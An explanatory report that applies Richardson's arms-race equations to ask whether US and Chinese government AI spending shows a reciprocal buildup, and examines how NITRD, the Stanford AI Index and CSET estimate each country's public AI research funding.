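# Measuring US and Chinese state AI spending to test for a reciprocal buildup

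## What reciprocal spending means and how Richardson modelled it

The governments of the United States and China both fund artificial intelligence (AI) research and companies, and buy AI systems for their armed forces. Politicians in both countries often describe this effort as a contest. One House Republican told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In October 2018 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told a study session that the country should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

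Scholars are warier of the phrase. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that they tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon, though that competition could include an arms race in military AI. *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, argues that the race framework obscures how the two countries' strategies differ, since private investment drives American AI and state planning drives Chinese AI.

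In a reciprocal buildup, the US and China each spend more on AI because the other does. If domestic causes or shared outside events drive each budget, the two states are on independent trajectories, even if their totals look alike. It is also possible that only one state is responding to the other. Which of these is happening is a question of fact, although whether to call it a "race" is partly a matter of taste.

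The political scientist Samuel Huntington made a similar distinction for weapons in *Arms Races* (1958). He defined an arms race as a form of reciprocal interaction between two states or coalitions, and said that much peacetime arming doesn't fit this definition. A government may arm to help industry or reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs a certain force regardless of what others do. For instance, the US Navy grew in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without regard to any other power.

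### Richardson's equations

The standard way to put reciprocity into numbers comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also did major work on the mathematics of weather. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. The Richardson model has one equation for each state:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Richardson's model described armaments. To apply it to AI, let x be American government spending on AI, y Chinese government spending on AI, and t time in years. Then dx/dt is the rate at which American spending is changing.

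The term ky is the reaction to the rival. Richardson called k a "defence coefficient"; the more general name is reaction coefficient. If k is 0.5, every unit of Chinese spending adds half a unit a year to the growth of American spending. The term −αx slows that growth, because spending becomes harder to increase as it rises. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, described α as a measure of the objection to the cost of rearmament. The constant g covers influences on spending that don't depend on how much either side already spends. For Richardson that meant grievance over treaties, and g could be negative if a nation was content. For AI, g would also have to include industrial policy, scientific ambition and enthusiasm for the technology. In the Chinese equation, l, β and h correspond to k, α and g.

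Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which means x = (ky + g)/α and y = (lx + h)/β. Substituting each expression into the other and solving gives the equilibrium:

x₀ = (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl)

y₀ = (lg + αh)/(αβ − kl)

This exists as long as αβ and kl differ. Whether spending actually moves towards it is another matter. Write X and Y for the distances of x and y from their equilibrium values. The constants drop out, leaving dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY, and eliminating Y leaves one equation in X whose solutions grow or shrink at rates λ satisfying

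λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the stability condition from the two values of λ, which are real, add up to −(α + β), and multiply to αβ − kl. Because their sum is negative, both values must be negative if αβ > kl, and any disturbance dies away. If αβ < kl, one value is positive and the distance from equilibrium grows exponentially. In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) use a graph to get the same condition, showing that with positive constants, the two lines along which spending does not change cross at positive levels only if αβ > kl.

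An extra unit of Chinese spending raises the level at which American spending comes to rest by k/α, and an extra unit of American spending raises the Chinese resting level by l/β. A full round, in which each country responds once to the other, therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/αβ. The increases shrink from round to round if kl/αβ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

If α = β = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, a full round of reactions multiplies an increase by 0.25, and the two states settle at 1.5/0.75 = 2 each. If only the reaction coefficients change, to 1.2 each, the multiplier becomes 1.44 and spending no longer settles. Two states that start at 2 each reach about 14 after five years and about 47 after ten.

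States can race without hostility. If the coefficients stay at 1.2 but g and h are −1, so that both states are content, the equilibrium is now at 5 each and is unstable. The states disarm if both begin at 4 but race if both begin at 6. Richardson thought that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent is only defensiveness, or, in his symbols, that they mistake k and l for g and h.

### Why parallel growth does not prove reciprocity

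It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see a reaction where there is none. If k = l = 0, neither government responds to the other. With α = β = 1 and g = h = 1, each budget settles at 1. If g and h then double, each budget settles at 2, exactly the level that the reacting pair reached in the example above.

Spending totals alone can't always show whether two states are reacting to each other. In that reacting pair the two budgets are equal, so the American equation reduces to dx/dt = 0.5x − x + 1, or 1 − 0.5x. A pair of states with no reaction, weaker cost pressure (α = β = 0.5) and the same constants also follows dx/dt = 1 − 0.5x. From the same starting point, both pairs produce identical figures in every year, so no statistical technique can tell them apart from the totals.

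Economists call this an identification problem, and it affected Richardson's own test. He assumed that the two European alliances before 1914 were alike, added their equations together, and fitted a line to their combined defence budgets. The slope was about 0.73 a year, but it measures only the difference k − α. The line would have fitted equally well if the two blocs had ignored each other and internal pressure had made each budget grow in proportion to its own size. Smith (2020) points out more generally in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that exponential growth can come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third.

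Smith adds that even α has no settled meaning. It could be fatigue, as Richardson thought, the speed at which a government moves towards a spending level it has already chosen, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same in each case, so estimating α does not reveal which interpretation is correct.

At least four patterns can explain two rising budgets. In mutual reaction, k and l are both positive. In one-sided reaction, only one of them is. Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined was close to a reaction coefficient written as a rule, and it would have bound Britain whether or not any other country responded. In a common shock, k and l are zero, but an outside event, such as a technical breakthrough that both governments notice at once, raises g and h together. In independent domestic growth, k and l are also zero, and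 g and h rise for unrelated reasons, at times determined by domestic politics.

The table shows these with α = β = 1 and both constants starting at 1. Each cell gives the levels at which American and Chinese spending settle.

| Pattern | k, l | At the start | Both constants double | Only China's constant doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual reaction | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 2.67, 3.33 |
| One-sided reaction (US reacts) | 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
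| No reaction (common shock or domestic growth) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |

When both constants double, both budgets double in every row. The patterns differ only in the last column, where something raises Chinese spending without directly affecting American spending. If American spending then changes, the United States is reacting to China. If Chinese spending ends up above 2, China is reacting to the American reaction. The useful evidence is therefore a change that directly affects only one government, and a long period of shared growth is much weaker evidence than it seems. Common shock and domestic growth share a row because neither involves a reaction; only the timing and origin of the changes in g and h can distinguish them.

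Even declared enemies may not react to each other's spending. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of states commonly described as being in arms races and found that in most pairs, each state's spending was independent of the other's.

Even when officials cite the rival, their spending may not be a response to it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on what she calls an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, some American programmes that mention China would have existed without the rivalry. Conversely, Huntington warned that a state which announces an absolute goal, a fixed force it claims to need regardless of others, may be hiding from its rivals, or from itself, that it is trying to get ahead of them.

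### What each government reacts to

In the equations, each state responds to the other's true level, but real governments respond to what they believe that level to be. Huntington treated information about the rival as a precondition for any arms race, but that information can be poor. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. In 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force an extra $900 million, influenced by reports of Soviet aircraft production that later looked considerably exaggerated. Congress was reacting to the Soviet Union, but this would be hard to detect by comparing American budgets with actual Soviet output. For AI, the y in the American equation is Washington's estimate of Chinese spending.

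A government may also respond to something other than the level of its rival's arms. Richardson considered a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the rival's arms and its own. That system is always stable, so two states can react to each other constantly without runaway growth. He rejected it as an adequate account because arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that this sort of rivalry had some effect. Beckmann and colleagues propose another version, in which each side reacts to the rival's latest *increase*. If both respond less than one for one, each state's spending eventually returns to the level it would have chosen alone, so the reaction would show up only in the timing of the budgets.

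Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, raises a more basic objection than the choice of variable. Richardson's models contain no choices, so nobody in them weighs costs or looks ahead. Richardson partly agreed. He called his treatment a caricature, and said elsewhere that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations are still useful for defining a reciprocal buildup, but they are a weak basis for assuming that one exists.

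### What counts as spending

The equations need a number each for x and y, but published "AI spending" figures mix several kinds of money. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) lists, as signs of one arms race, a $52 billion three-year plan from the Chinese company Alibaba, an $11 billion innovation fund from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, an $8 billion national AI industry fund, and 20 billion euros for European Union computing sites. None of these is an annual government budget, and the European money is neither American nor Chinese.

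American federal money passes through four steps. The President sends Congress a budget request, which Congress need not adopt. Congress then passes an appropriation, a law that gives an agency "budget authority", meaning permission to commit a certain amount for a certain purpose. The agency signs a contract or awards a grant, which creates an obligation, defined by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) as a legally binding commitment. Finally, the government makes the payment, which is called an outlay.

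Years can separate these steps. The Defense Department began fiscal year 2026 with $382.4 billion that Congress had appropriated earlier but the department had not yet obligated, according to *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*, from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Outlays lag further, since one year's payments may settle commitments from previous years, as CRS's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* notes. Official totals for the same year can therefore differ and still be correct. For example, the President's Budget reports federal research as budget authority, while the government's statistical survey of research funding reports obligations, according to *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

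A comparison of same-year budgets can miss an American reaction to Chinese spending, because US budgets are prepared long in advance. According to CRS's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), work on a President's budget begins about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers, which starts on 1 October, and agencies usually submit their requests in September, 13 months before. Suppose China had announced a large AI programme in November 2025. American agencies would normally have submitted their fiscal 2027 requests two months earlier. Unless the White House revised those requests or Congress added money itself, the American response would first appear in fiscal 2028, which begins nearly two years after the announcement.

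Spending comparisons also depend on what the money buys. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has long defined research and development (R&D) in its statistics as systematic creative work that adds to the stock of knowledge or devises new applications of it. Procurement is the purchase of finished goods and services. Many weapons projects involve both. *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) gives the example of an air defence system that already works. Building a trial batch is pre-production and falls outside R&D, but if the trials expose a fault, the development work to fix it counts as R&D. An equity investment differs from both R&D and procurement because the government gets a share of a company, which it may later sell at a profit or a loss. Chinese guidance funds, which are state-backed and seek outside capital in addition to the government's own, make this kind of investment.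 Comparing a fund's target size with American research obligations would mean comparing public and private capital that the fund hopes to raise with signed public commitments.

Finally, a figure may be an annual flow or an accumulated stock. The federal deficit is a flow, the amount by which outlays exceed revenues in one year, and the federal debt is the stock built up by past deficits. Richardson's x was a level of arms, which sounds like a stock, but he tested the model with annual defence budgets, which are flows. The difference can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a government spends 10 a year on AI computing for five years. If x is annual spending, dx/dt is zero and there is no buildup. If x is the installed equipment, it has grown to 50, less whatever has worn out, and a rival tracking it had a reason to respond every year. Anyone who compares annual budgets assumes that each government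 responds to the other's current spending and ignores what earlier spending has bought.

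## What US government records show about AI spending

The US government publishes detailed budgets, but none has a line for AI as a whole. Federal research money has no central source, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) explains. Each agency draws up its own research budget, mostly to serve its own mission, and the federal total comes from adding these budgets up afterwards. Some agencies also pay for research from accounts that fund other activities. Estimating federal AI spending therefore means deciding which parts of many budgets are about AI.

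US government documents can give different AI spending figures for the same agency. The National Science Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its budget request, lists $465.2 million in AI funding for fiscal 2019 and a request of $868.1 million for fiscal 2021. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) gives $458.1 million and $831.2 million for the same agency and years.

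### How NITRD counts AI

The closest thing to a federal AI budget comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which grew out of a 1991 law. NITRD coordinates computing research across the government and compiles an annual report on it. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, sends the report to Congress as a supplement to the President's Budget. In it, agencies list their funding under 12 headings, such as cybersecurity, robotics and large-scale data.

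NITRD had no separate heading for AI until 2019. That February, an executive order required agencies to account for AI research in a standard way, so NITRD created an AI heading and also asked agencies to identify the AI research under its other headings. The fiscal 2020 request became the baseline. NITRD left out the Defense Department and DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, because their figures were not available. According to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, the new figures are comparable only with NITRD's other AI figures. The series has no figures for years before fiscal 2020, except one for fiscal 2019 that came out later.

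Agencies report research that is mainly about AI under the AI heading, and NITRD calls it core AI. Examples include machine learning, machine vision and chips designed for neural networks. The AI crosscut is AI research that agencies report under other headings, such as work on robots or on managing large datasets. A brain-inspired chip optimised for neural networks is core AI, but brain-inspired computing in general belongs under high-capability computing.

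For a programme in the crosscut, the agency leaves the full amount under the original heading and adds only the AI-related fraction to the AI total. That fraction is an estimate, and for some agencies the crosscut amount is larger than the core. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, reported $290.3 million of core AI and $979.8 million of crosscut AI for fiscal 2024.

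The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) defines NITRD's "actual" figures as the final budget authority for the year, so they are also not records of cash. An "enacted" figure covers what agencies expect to fund from the appropriations Congress has passed.

### The series and its breaks

The table gives NITRD's totals in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The core AI total is the rightmost one in each row.

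| Fiscal year and coverage | Request | Enacted or estimated | Actual | Core AI | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, non-defence | – | – | 1,114.6 | 627.7 | Series starts |
| 2020, non-defence | 973.5 | 1,118.3 | 1,426.0 | 797.5 | NIH counts more research as AI in the actual |
| 2021, non-defence | 1,502.5 | 1,534.4 | 1,753.7 | 1,061.2 | NIH does so again in the actual |
| 2021, with defence | – | – | 2,409.6 | 1,578.2 | Defence enters |
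| 2022, non-defence | 1,670.2 | 1,728.2 | – | 1,073.7 | |
| 2022, with defence | – | 2,550.3 | 2,914.1 | 1,838.6 | Army core AI first appears |
| 2023, non-defence | 1,844.2 | – | – | 1,177.2 | |
| 2023, with defence | 2,647.3 | 2,949.2 | 3,121.9 | 1,914.2 | |
| 2024, with defence | 3,085.8 | 2,977.5 | 3,911.3 | 2,237.0 | Actual includes supplemental funds |
| 2025, with defence | 3,316.1 | 4,191.3 | – | 2,357.4 | Estimate includes supplemental funds |
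| 2026, with defence | 2,822.8 | – | – | 1,834.0 | |

"Non-defence" here means outside the Defense Department, so it still includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons.

The government added defence to its published AI figures in two steps. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021) included some defence AI research from the crosscut but no public figure for the Pentagon's core AI. In November 2022, the council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) added that figure and recalculated the total back to fiscal 2021, which raised the 2021 total by $655.9 million, or 37%. Comparing the old 2020 figure with the new 2021 one gives growth of 69% in a year, while the figure for non-defence agencies alone grew 23%.

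A change in reporting can easily be mistaken for a change in policy. NITRD's total computing request, which includes AI, rose by $1.8 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023. The budget chapter attributes the increase to the Defense Department reporting its AI figures for the first time. In the same document's cover letter to Congress, however, the President's science adviser wrote that the increase emphasised the Biden administration's commitment to safe and robust machine learning.

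Some of the growth in defence AI spending after 2021 also seems to come from changes in reporting. Army AI research is listed at zero in fiscal 2021 and $75.3 million in fiscal 2022. The zero very likely means that the Army had not yet reported its figures. That $75.3 million accounts for 45% of the apparent rise in defence AI spending between the two years.

The records also contain smaller oddities. The November 2022 tables list all Department of Veterans Affairs funding under communication networks, although the accompanying text attributes the department's latest increase entirely to AI. This was probably a clerical error, and it left $42 million out of the fiscal 2023 AI request. ARPA-E, an energy research agency, reported $170.2 million of AI research in fiscal 2019, 15% of the federal total, and none in fiscal 2020.

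### How one agency's estimates move the total

NIH has to estimate how much of its computing research outside the AI heading is really AI, and the estimated share has changed in almost every report. This may be the most important break in the data, though it is the least visible. Dividing NIH's crosscut by its total for the other headings gives 9% in the 2020 report, 12% in the 2021 report and 19% in the 2022 report. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* gives an NIH crosscut of $808 million for the fiscal 2025 request, or 29%. The share is 36% in the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026).

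In each of the reports from 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2026, the AI share is practically the same for all three fiscal years covered, then jumps in the next report. For fiscal 2021, it was 12% in one report and 19% in the next. This suggests that NIH applies a set of percentages to its budget and occasionally revises them, rather than adding up AI projects year by year. A rising share is still plausible, because AI did spread through medical research in these years.

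If NIH had kept to 9%, its crosscut for fiscal 2024 would have been about $740 million lower, a difference equal to almost a fifth of all the AI research that NITRD counted. Agencies other than the Pentagon account for $3,105.7 million of the 2024 total, nearly three times their 2019 figure. NIH accounts for 54% of that increase, and its crosscut alone for 42%. The totals don't show how much of this was new AI research and how much was existing research with a new label.

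Revisions like these can also change how large a proposed increase looks. NITRD described the fiscal 2021 request as a 54% increase over the 2020 request. The increase was 34% over what Congress had enacted for 2020, and only 5% over the 2020 actual, published in December 2021. The 5% figure isn't a fair comparison either, since nobody recalculated the 2021 request using the new percentages.

In 2020 the Trump administration promised to double non-defence research funding for AI and quantum information science by fiscal 2022. Such a promise gives agencies a reason to fund more AI research, but also to classify more of their existing research as AI, which makes reported increases harder to interpret.

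The latest revision, published in May 2026, is the biggest so far. It raised NITRD's fiscal 2024 figure from $2,977.5 million enacted to $3,911.3 million actual, an increase of 31%. Earlier reports listed supplemental funds, which Congress provides outside the regular annual appropriations, on separate lines. The May 2026 report includes them in the totals, but they explain little of the increase. Core AI rose by $448 million, and the report identifies only $78.3 million of core AI funding as supplemental. The Energy Department's core AI figure for fiscal 2024, excluding nuclear security, rose from $157.7 million to $291.6 million.

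### What happened in fiscal 2026

The President's request for fiscal 2026 included just over $2.8 billion for AI research, 15% less than the 2025 request and 33% less than the 2025 estimate. Compared with that estimate, the request was 22% lower for core AI and 46% lower for the crosscut.

NIH and NSF account for 65% of the fall, and the administration wanted to shrink both agencies in general, so the fall does not show a decision to cut AI. NIH's AI crosscut falls by 40.9%, exactly as much as its computing research as a whole, which is what fixed percentages would produce. The National Science and Technology Council says the requests reduce nearly all computing research because agencies were looking for savings and because final figures in high-priority areas tend to exceed the amounts requested.

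Congress then rejected much of the request. It gave NIH $19.6 billion more than the President had asked for, and gave NSF more than double the request, according to the Congressional Research Service. Compared with 2025, NIH's appropriation rose by 1% and NSF's fell by 3%. The appropriations laws set amounts for agencies and programmes but give no total for AI. The May 2026 report came out after Congress had acted, but its 2026 column still lists the President's proposals.

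As a rough estimate, if AI research at NIH and NSF moved in line with their appropriations and every other agency received exactly what the President requested for AI, the total would be about $3.7 billion, 12% below the 2025 estimate. The true figure could be higher, since Congress also gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA more than the President had requested. New initiatives could also change the total. The budget request proposed cutting the Energy Department's core AI spending from $401.1 million to $313.3 million, but six months later, in November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, an AI programme for science led by that department.

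The May 2026 NITRD report has no column for fiscal 2027. It came out a year after the budget it supplements and seven months into fiscal 2026. The reports for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2025 also came out after those years had begun. A foreign government that relied on these reports to follow American AI research would have been reacting to outdated information.

### Counting awards instead of budgets

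Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics from a Stanford University institute, uses public procurement data to count AI-related awards, rather than asking agencies how much of their budget is for AI. The awards are grants, contracts and "other transactions", which are agreements that agencies make outside the usual procurement rules, often for prototypes.

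The index puts American public investment at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. This is a running total, so subtracting each year's total from the next gives the annual amount. The table shows both in billions of dollars, beside NITRD's actual figures.

| Year | AI Index running total | AI Index annual flow | NITRD actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.08 | 0.08 | – |
| 2014 | 0.21 | 0.13 | – |
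| 2015 | 0.33 | 0.12 | – |
| 2016 | 0.47 | 0.14 | – |
| 2017 | 0.74 | 0.27 | – |
| 2018 | 1.23 | 0.49 | – |
| 2019 | 2.04 | 0.81 | 1.11 (non-defence) |
| 2020 | 3.28 | 1.24 | 1.43 (non-defence) |
| 2021 | 5.72 | 2.44 | 2.41 |
| 2022 | 9.72 | 4.00 | 2.91 |
| 2023 | 14.59 | 4.87 | 3.12 |
| 2024 | 20.44 | 5.85 | 3.91 |

Stanford HAI compares twelve years of public awards, totaling $20.4 billion, with a single year of private American investment in AI, which was $285.9 billion in 2025. Public awards in 2024 alone were $5.85 billion, about 2% of the private figure.

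The AI Index's figure is now well above NITRD's, mainly because it covers more kinds of spending. NITRD counts only research and development, while the AI Index also includes contracts for finished software, computing services and consultants who install AI systems. The gap should widen as agencies move from studying AI to using it.

But the index was below NITRD's total in 2019 and 2020, even though that total then left out the Pentagon. Some federal research never produces an award, because government scientists do it in government laboratories. NITRD's total can include this work, which a count of awards misses, as well as the AI fraction of a broad programme whose grants hardly mention AI.

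Timing differs too. NITRD counts budget authority, while an award appears only after an agency has chosen a recipient. The Defense Department, for instance, has two years to commit its research appropriations, so money in NITRD's figure for one year may appear in the next year's awards.

Counting AI-related awards means deciding which ones are related to AI, and the obvious evidence is how agencies and contractors describe them. Both have had good reasons to mention AI more often in recent years. If a data-analysis contract from 2016 were renewed in 2023 as an AI contract, the count would rise without any change in the work.

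How fast American spending appears to have grown depends on which series is used. Between 2021 and 2024, when both cover defence, the AI Index flow grew by a factor of 2.4 and NITRD's total by a factor of 1.6. Both series show growth, and both show annual federal spending of the kinds they cover in the single-digit billions of dollars.

### What the Pentagon spends

The Pentagon's core AI and crosscut figures in the May 2026 report total $805.6 million for fiscal 2024, $854.5 million for 2025 and $636.1 million requested for 2026. The 2026 AI request is less than 1% of the department's $112.9 billion research request, even after excluding the $37.1 billion of supplemental money that the research request assumed.

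These figures are almost certainly a small part of the Pentagon's AI effort. Federal Budget IQ (2019), a budget newsletter, reported that in September 2019 Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, put the department's AI investment at nearly $1 billion. His figure included DARPA, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Project Maven, which applied AI to drone footage, and other programmes. NITRD's first full defence figure, which is for two years later, was a third lower, most likely because Kratsios included efforts to put AI into service and NITRD counted only research.

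The federal definition of research excludes much military software. Since fiscal 2017 the White House budget office has left what it calls "non-experimental development" out of federal research totals. The Pentagon's categories for this work cover upgrades to systems already in use and some software programmes, so an AI upgrade to a working surveillance system could be left out. Budget totals for "AI and autonomy", by contrast, can include the purchase of drones and unmanned boats. Most of the price of a drone may be for its airframe, engine and sensors. Adding such a total to NITRD's figure would therefore mix research with hardware, and it would also count some projects twice.

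Measures of DARPA's AI spending can depend heavily on which budget headings are counted. Funding for its core AI research fell from $412.0 million in fiscal 2021 to $322.3 million in 2024, and the request for 2026 was $241.8 million. Funding for its electronics research more than doubled over the same period, from $327.8 million to $677.2 million, and the request for 2026 was $1,001.2 million. Some of this electronics work may matter for AI, which depends on advanced chips, but the AI crosscut has no entry for DARPA. NITRD's AI series could therefore show a decline even if the US government were responding to China by funding better chips.

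The totals exclude classified work. They began to include defence in 2022, but only its unclassified programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ (2023). The National Security Agency and IARPA, the research arm of the intelligence agencies, both take part in NITRD, but neither has its own line in the budget tables. The AI Index has a similar gap because it relies on public records. Nobody outside the government can say how large classified spending is, or whether it grows at the same rate as unclassified spending. This complicates any test of rivalry, because a direct response to China seems most likely in secret military and intelligence programmes.

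### Company shares and tax breaks

Governments can also support AI by buying shares in companies. In August 2025 the federal government took an equity stake in the American chipmaker Intel. NITRD's series doesn't cover this because buying shares is not research. The AI Index counts grants, contracts and other transactions, so a share purchase would appear only if the money had already gone through one of those.

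The government's stake in Intel is hard to enter in an AI budget because its final cost depends on what the shares are worth when the government sells them. Intel also makes chips for ordinary computers, so only part of the stake relates to AI, and counting the full price would overstate the support. Leaving the stake out would miss a large federal commitment to the industry that AI depends on.

Many state governments also help by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax. If a company buys $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax, an exemption saves it $60 million. The state collects less tax but does not appropriate or pay out anything, so the money appears in neither series. The benefit recurs because companies replace servers every few years.

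Not all of that $60 million would be AI spending, since data centres also store photographs and run payrolls. The exemption also costs the state the full $60 million only if the company would have built there anyway; otherwise, the state has given up revenue it would never have received. States offer these exemptions largely to compete with one another for investment, so even a complete national total would be weak evidence of a response to China.

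## Estimates of Chinese public spending on AI research

China's Finance Ministry publishes yearly totals for science and technology spending but doesn't show how much goes to AI. In the late 2010s, the best-known figure came from a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, who said in July 2018 that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* quoted her forecast in December 2019.

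Reaching $70 billion would have taken growth of about 80% a year. Jamieson did not say that this was government money or that it was for research, and the method behind the estimate is unpublished. But commentators often treated the figure as Chinese government research spending. One article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend on AI research in fiscal 2020. China's central and local governments together spent only about $63 billion on all research and development in 2018.

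Two teams of American researchers then tried to estimate China's public spending on AI research from Chinese documents. Both estimates are for 2018, several years before ChatGPT, so they are out of date, and a single year can't show whether spending was rising.

### How CSET reached a few billion dollars

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extrapolated from two programmes whose projects they could examine. They estimated what share of those projects was AI and applied that share to the Finance Ministry's research spending totals.

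The ministry reported that central and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan on science and technology in 2018. Three of the ministry's headings correspond to research and development: 64.9 billion yuan for basic research, 175.7 billion for applied research and 196.0 billion for experimental development. These total about 436.7 billion yuan, or $63.3 billion at the rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar that Acharya and Arnold used. China's statistics bureau counts public research spending separately, and its total for 2017 was 349 billion yuan, compared with the ministry's 396 billion. This difference is small compared with the uncertainties in the next steps.

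For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work, as their sample. They searched a commercial database of grants for AI keywords and found 1,268 grants from 2018, worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the foundation's grant money. The keywords included "random forest" and "support vector machine", statistical methods used in many sciences, and several of the largest matching grants seemed to have little to do with AI. The foundation's breakdown of its main programme gave 1.2% for AI, or 3.2% for AI and automation together. Acharya and Arnold settled on a share of 1% to 3%, which puts spending on basic AI research at between 650 million and 2 billion yuan.

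Applied research and experimental development affect the result far more, because they make up 371.8 billion yuan of the total. For these categories, Acharya and Arnold sampled the National Key R&D Programmes, through which the central government invites proposals on practical problems, from robots to transport. They read 40 calls for proposals, which described 594 sub-projects and offered 13.6 billion yuan. Under a strict standard, which required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or a related method, 22 sub-projects counted as AI. Under a generous standard, which also included anything "smart", robotic or autonomous, 85 did.

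The calls don't give a budget for each sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. This put AI at 3% of the funds on the strict standard and 13% on the generous one. They lowered the upper figure to 10%, because many "smart" infrastructure and robotics projects would spend heavily on hardware. They then applied the 3% and 10% shares to the whole 371.8 billion yuan, which gave a range of 11 billion to 37 billion yuan.

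Most of the estimate comes from this last multiplication. The calls covered less than 4% as much money as the pool they were used to represent, so each yuan of AI spending in the sample added about 27 yuan to the estimate. The sample also began too late. Projects receive approval three to five months after a call, so money spent in 2018 would mostly have come from calls in 2017 and early 2018, but the database Acharya and Arnold used began in October 2018. They described the assumption that the key programmes represent all applied research as "admittedly crude".

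The table shows the full calculation, including defence.

| Component | Research spending, billion yuan | Share assumed to be AI | AI research, billion yuan | AI research, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | 0.09–0.29 |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | 1.6–5.4 |
| Civilian total | 436.7 | – | 11.7–39 | 1.7–5.7 |
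| Defence | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | 0.3–2.7 |
| Total | – | – | 13.5–57.5 | 2.0–8.4 |

### The defence estimate

China does not publish a budget for military research, so the defence row is estimated from a gap in the accounts. Acharya and Arnold added up the ministry's detailed entries for science and technology and got 523.9 billion yuan, which left 308.8 billion of the 832.7 billion unexplained. Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, two scholars of Chinese science policy, had found a similar gap in the central government's accounts for 2011. They attributed it to defence agencies and estimated that 57.5% of it was research and development.

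Acharya and Arnold rounded that share to 60% and applied it to the unexplained money from 2018, which put military research at 185 billion yuan at most. They had no evidence on how the Chinese military divides its research among technologies, so they assumed that AI's share was between 1% and 10%, roughly as in civilian research. At 10%, military AI research would come to about 19 billion yuan, or $2.7 billion.

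One weakness is that most of the unexplained money was local. Only 88 billion yuan belonged to the central government, and Sun and Cao had studied central spending alone. Acharya and Arnold included the local money because they wanted an upper limit, and they thought it highly unlikely that all of it was military. If only the central money was military, the same method gives at most 5.3 billion yuan, or about $0.8 billion.

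The lower end of the range has the same problem. The figure of 1.8 billion yuan is based on an AI share of only 1%, but all 308.8 billion yuan is still counted as military. Counting only the central money would lower the figure to about 0.5 billion yuan, so the $0.3 billion in the table is not a true minimum.

Some evidence suggests that part of the local money was military. Sun and Cao attributed about 106 billion yuan of central science spending in 2011 to defence agencies, more than the whole central gap in 2018. Acharya and Arnold doubted that Chinese military research had shrunk during a period of rapid modernisation, and suspected that some of it had moved into local accounts. But their upper figure of 185 billion yuan implies that military research grew by 17% a year from 2011, faster than the 12.7% a year at which reported public research grew until 2017. At 12.7% a year, military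 research would have reached about 140 billion yuan.

Acharya and Arnold rated their certainty about the defence figure as very low, but journalists still compared it with American figures. MIT Technology Review noted that the United States planned to spend most of its AI budget on defence and so could be outspending China on military AI. It compared planned American spending for fiscal 2020 with an unexplained remainder in Chinese figures for 2018.

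### What the CSET estimate can support

Acharya and Arnold intended their estimate only as an order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence that China's public spending on AI research was a few billion dollars in 2018, and more confidence that it was not tens of billions.

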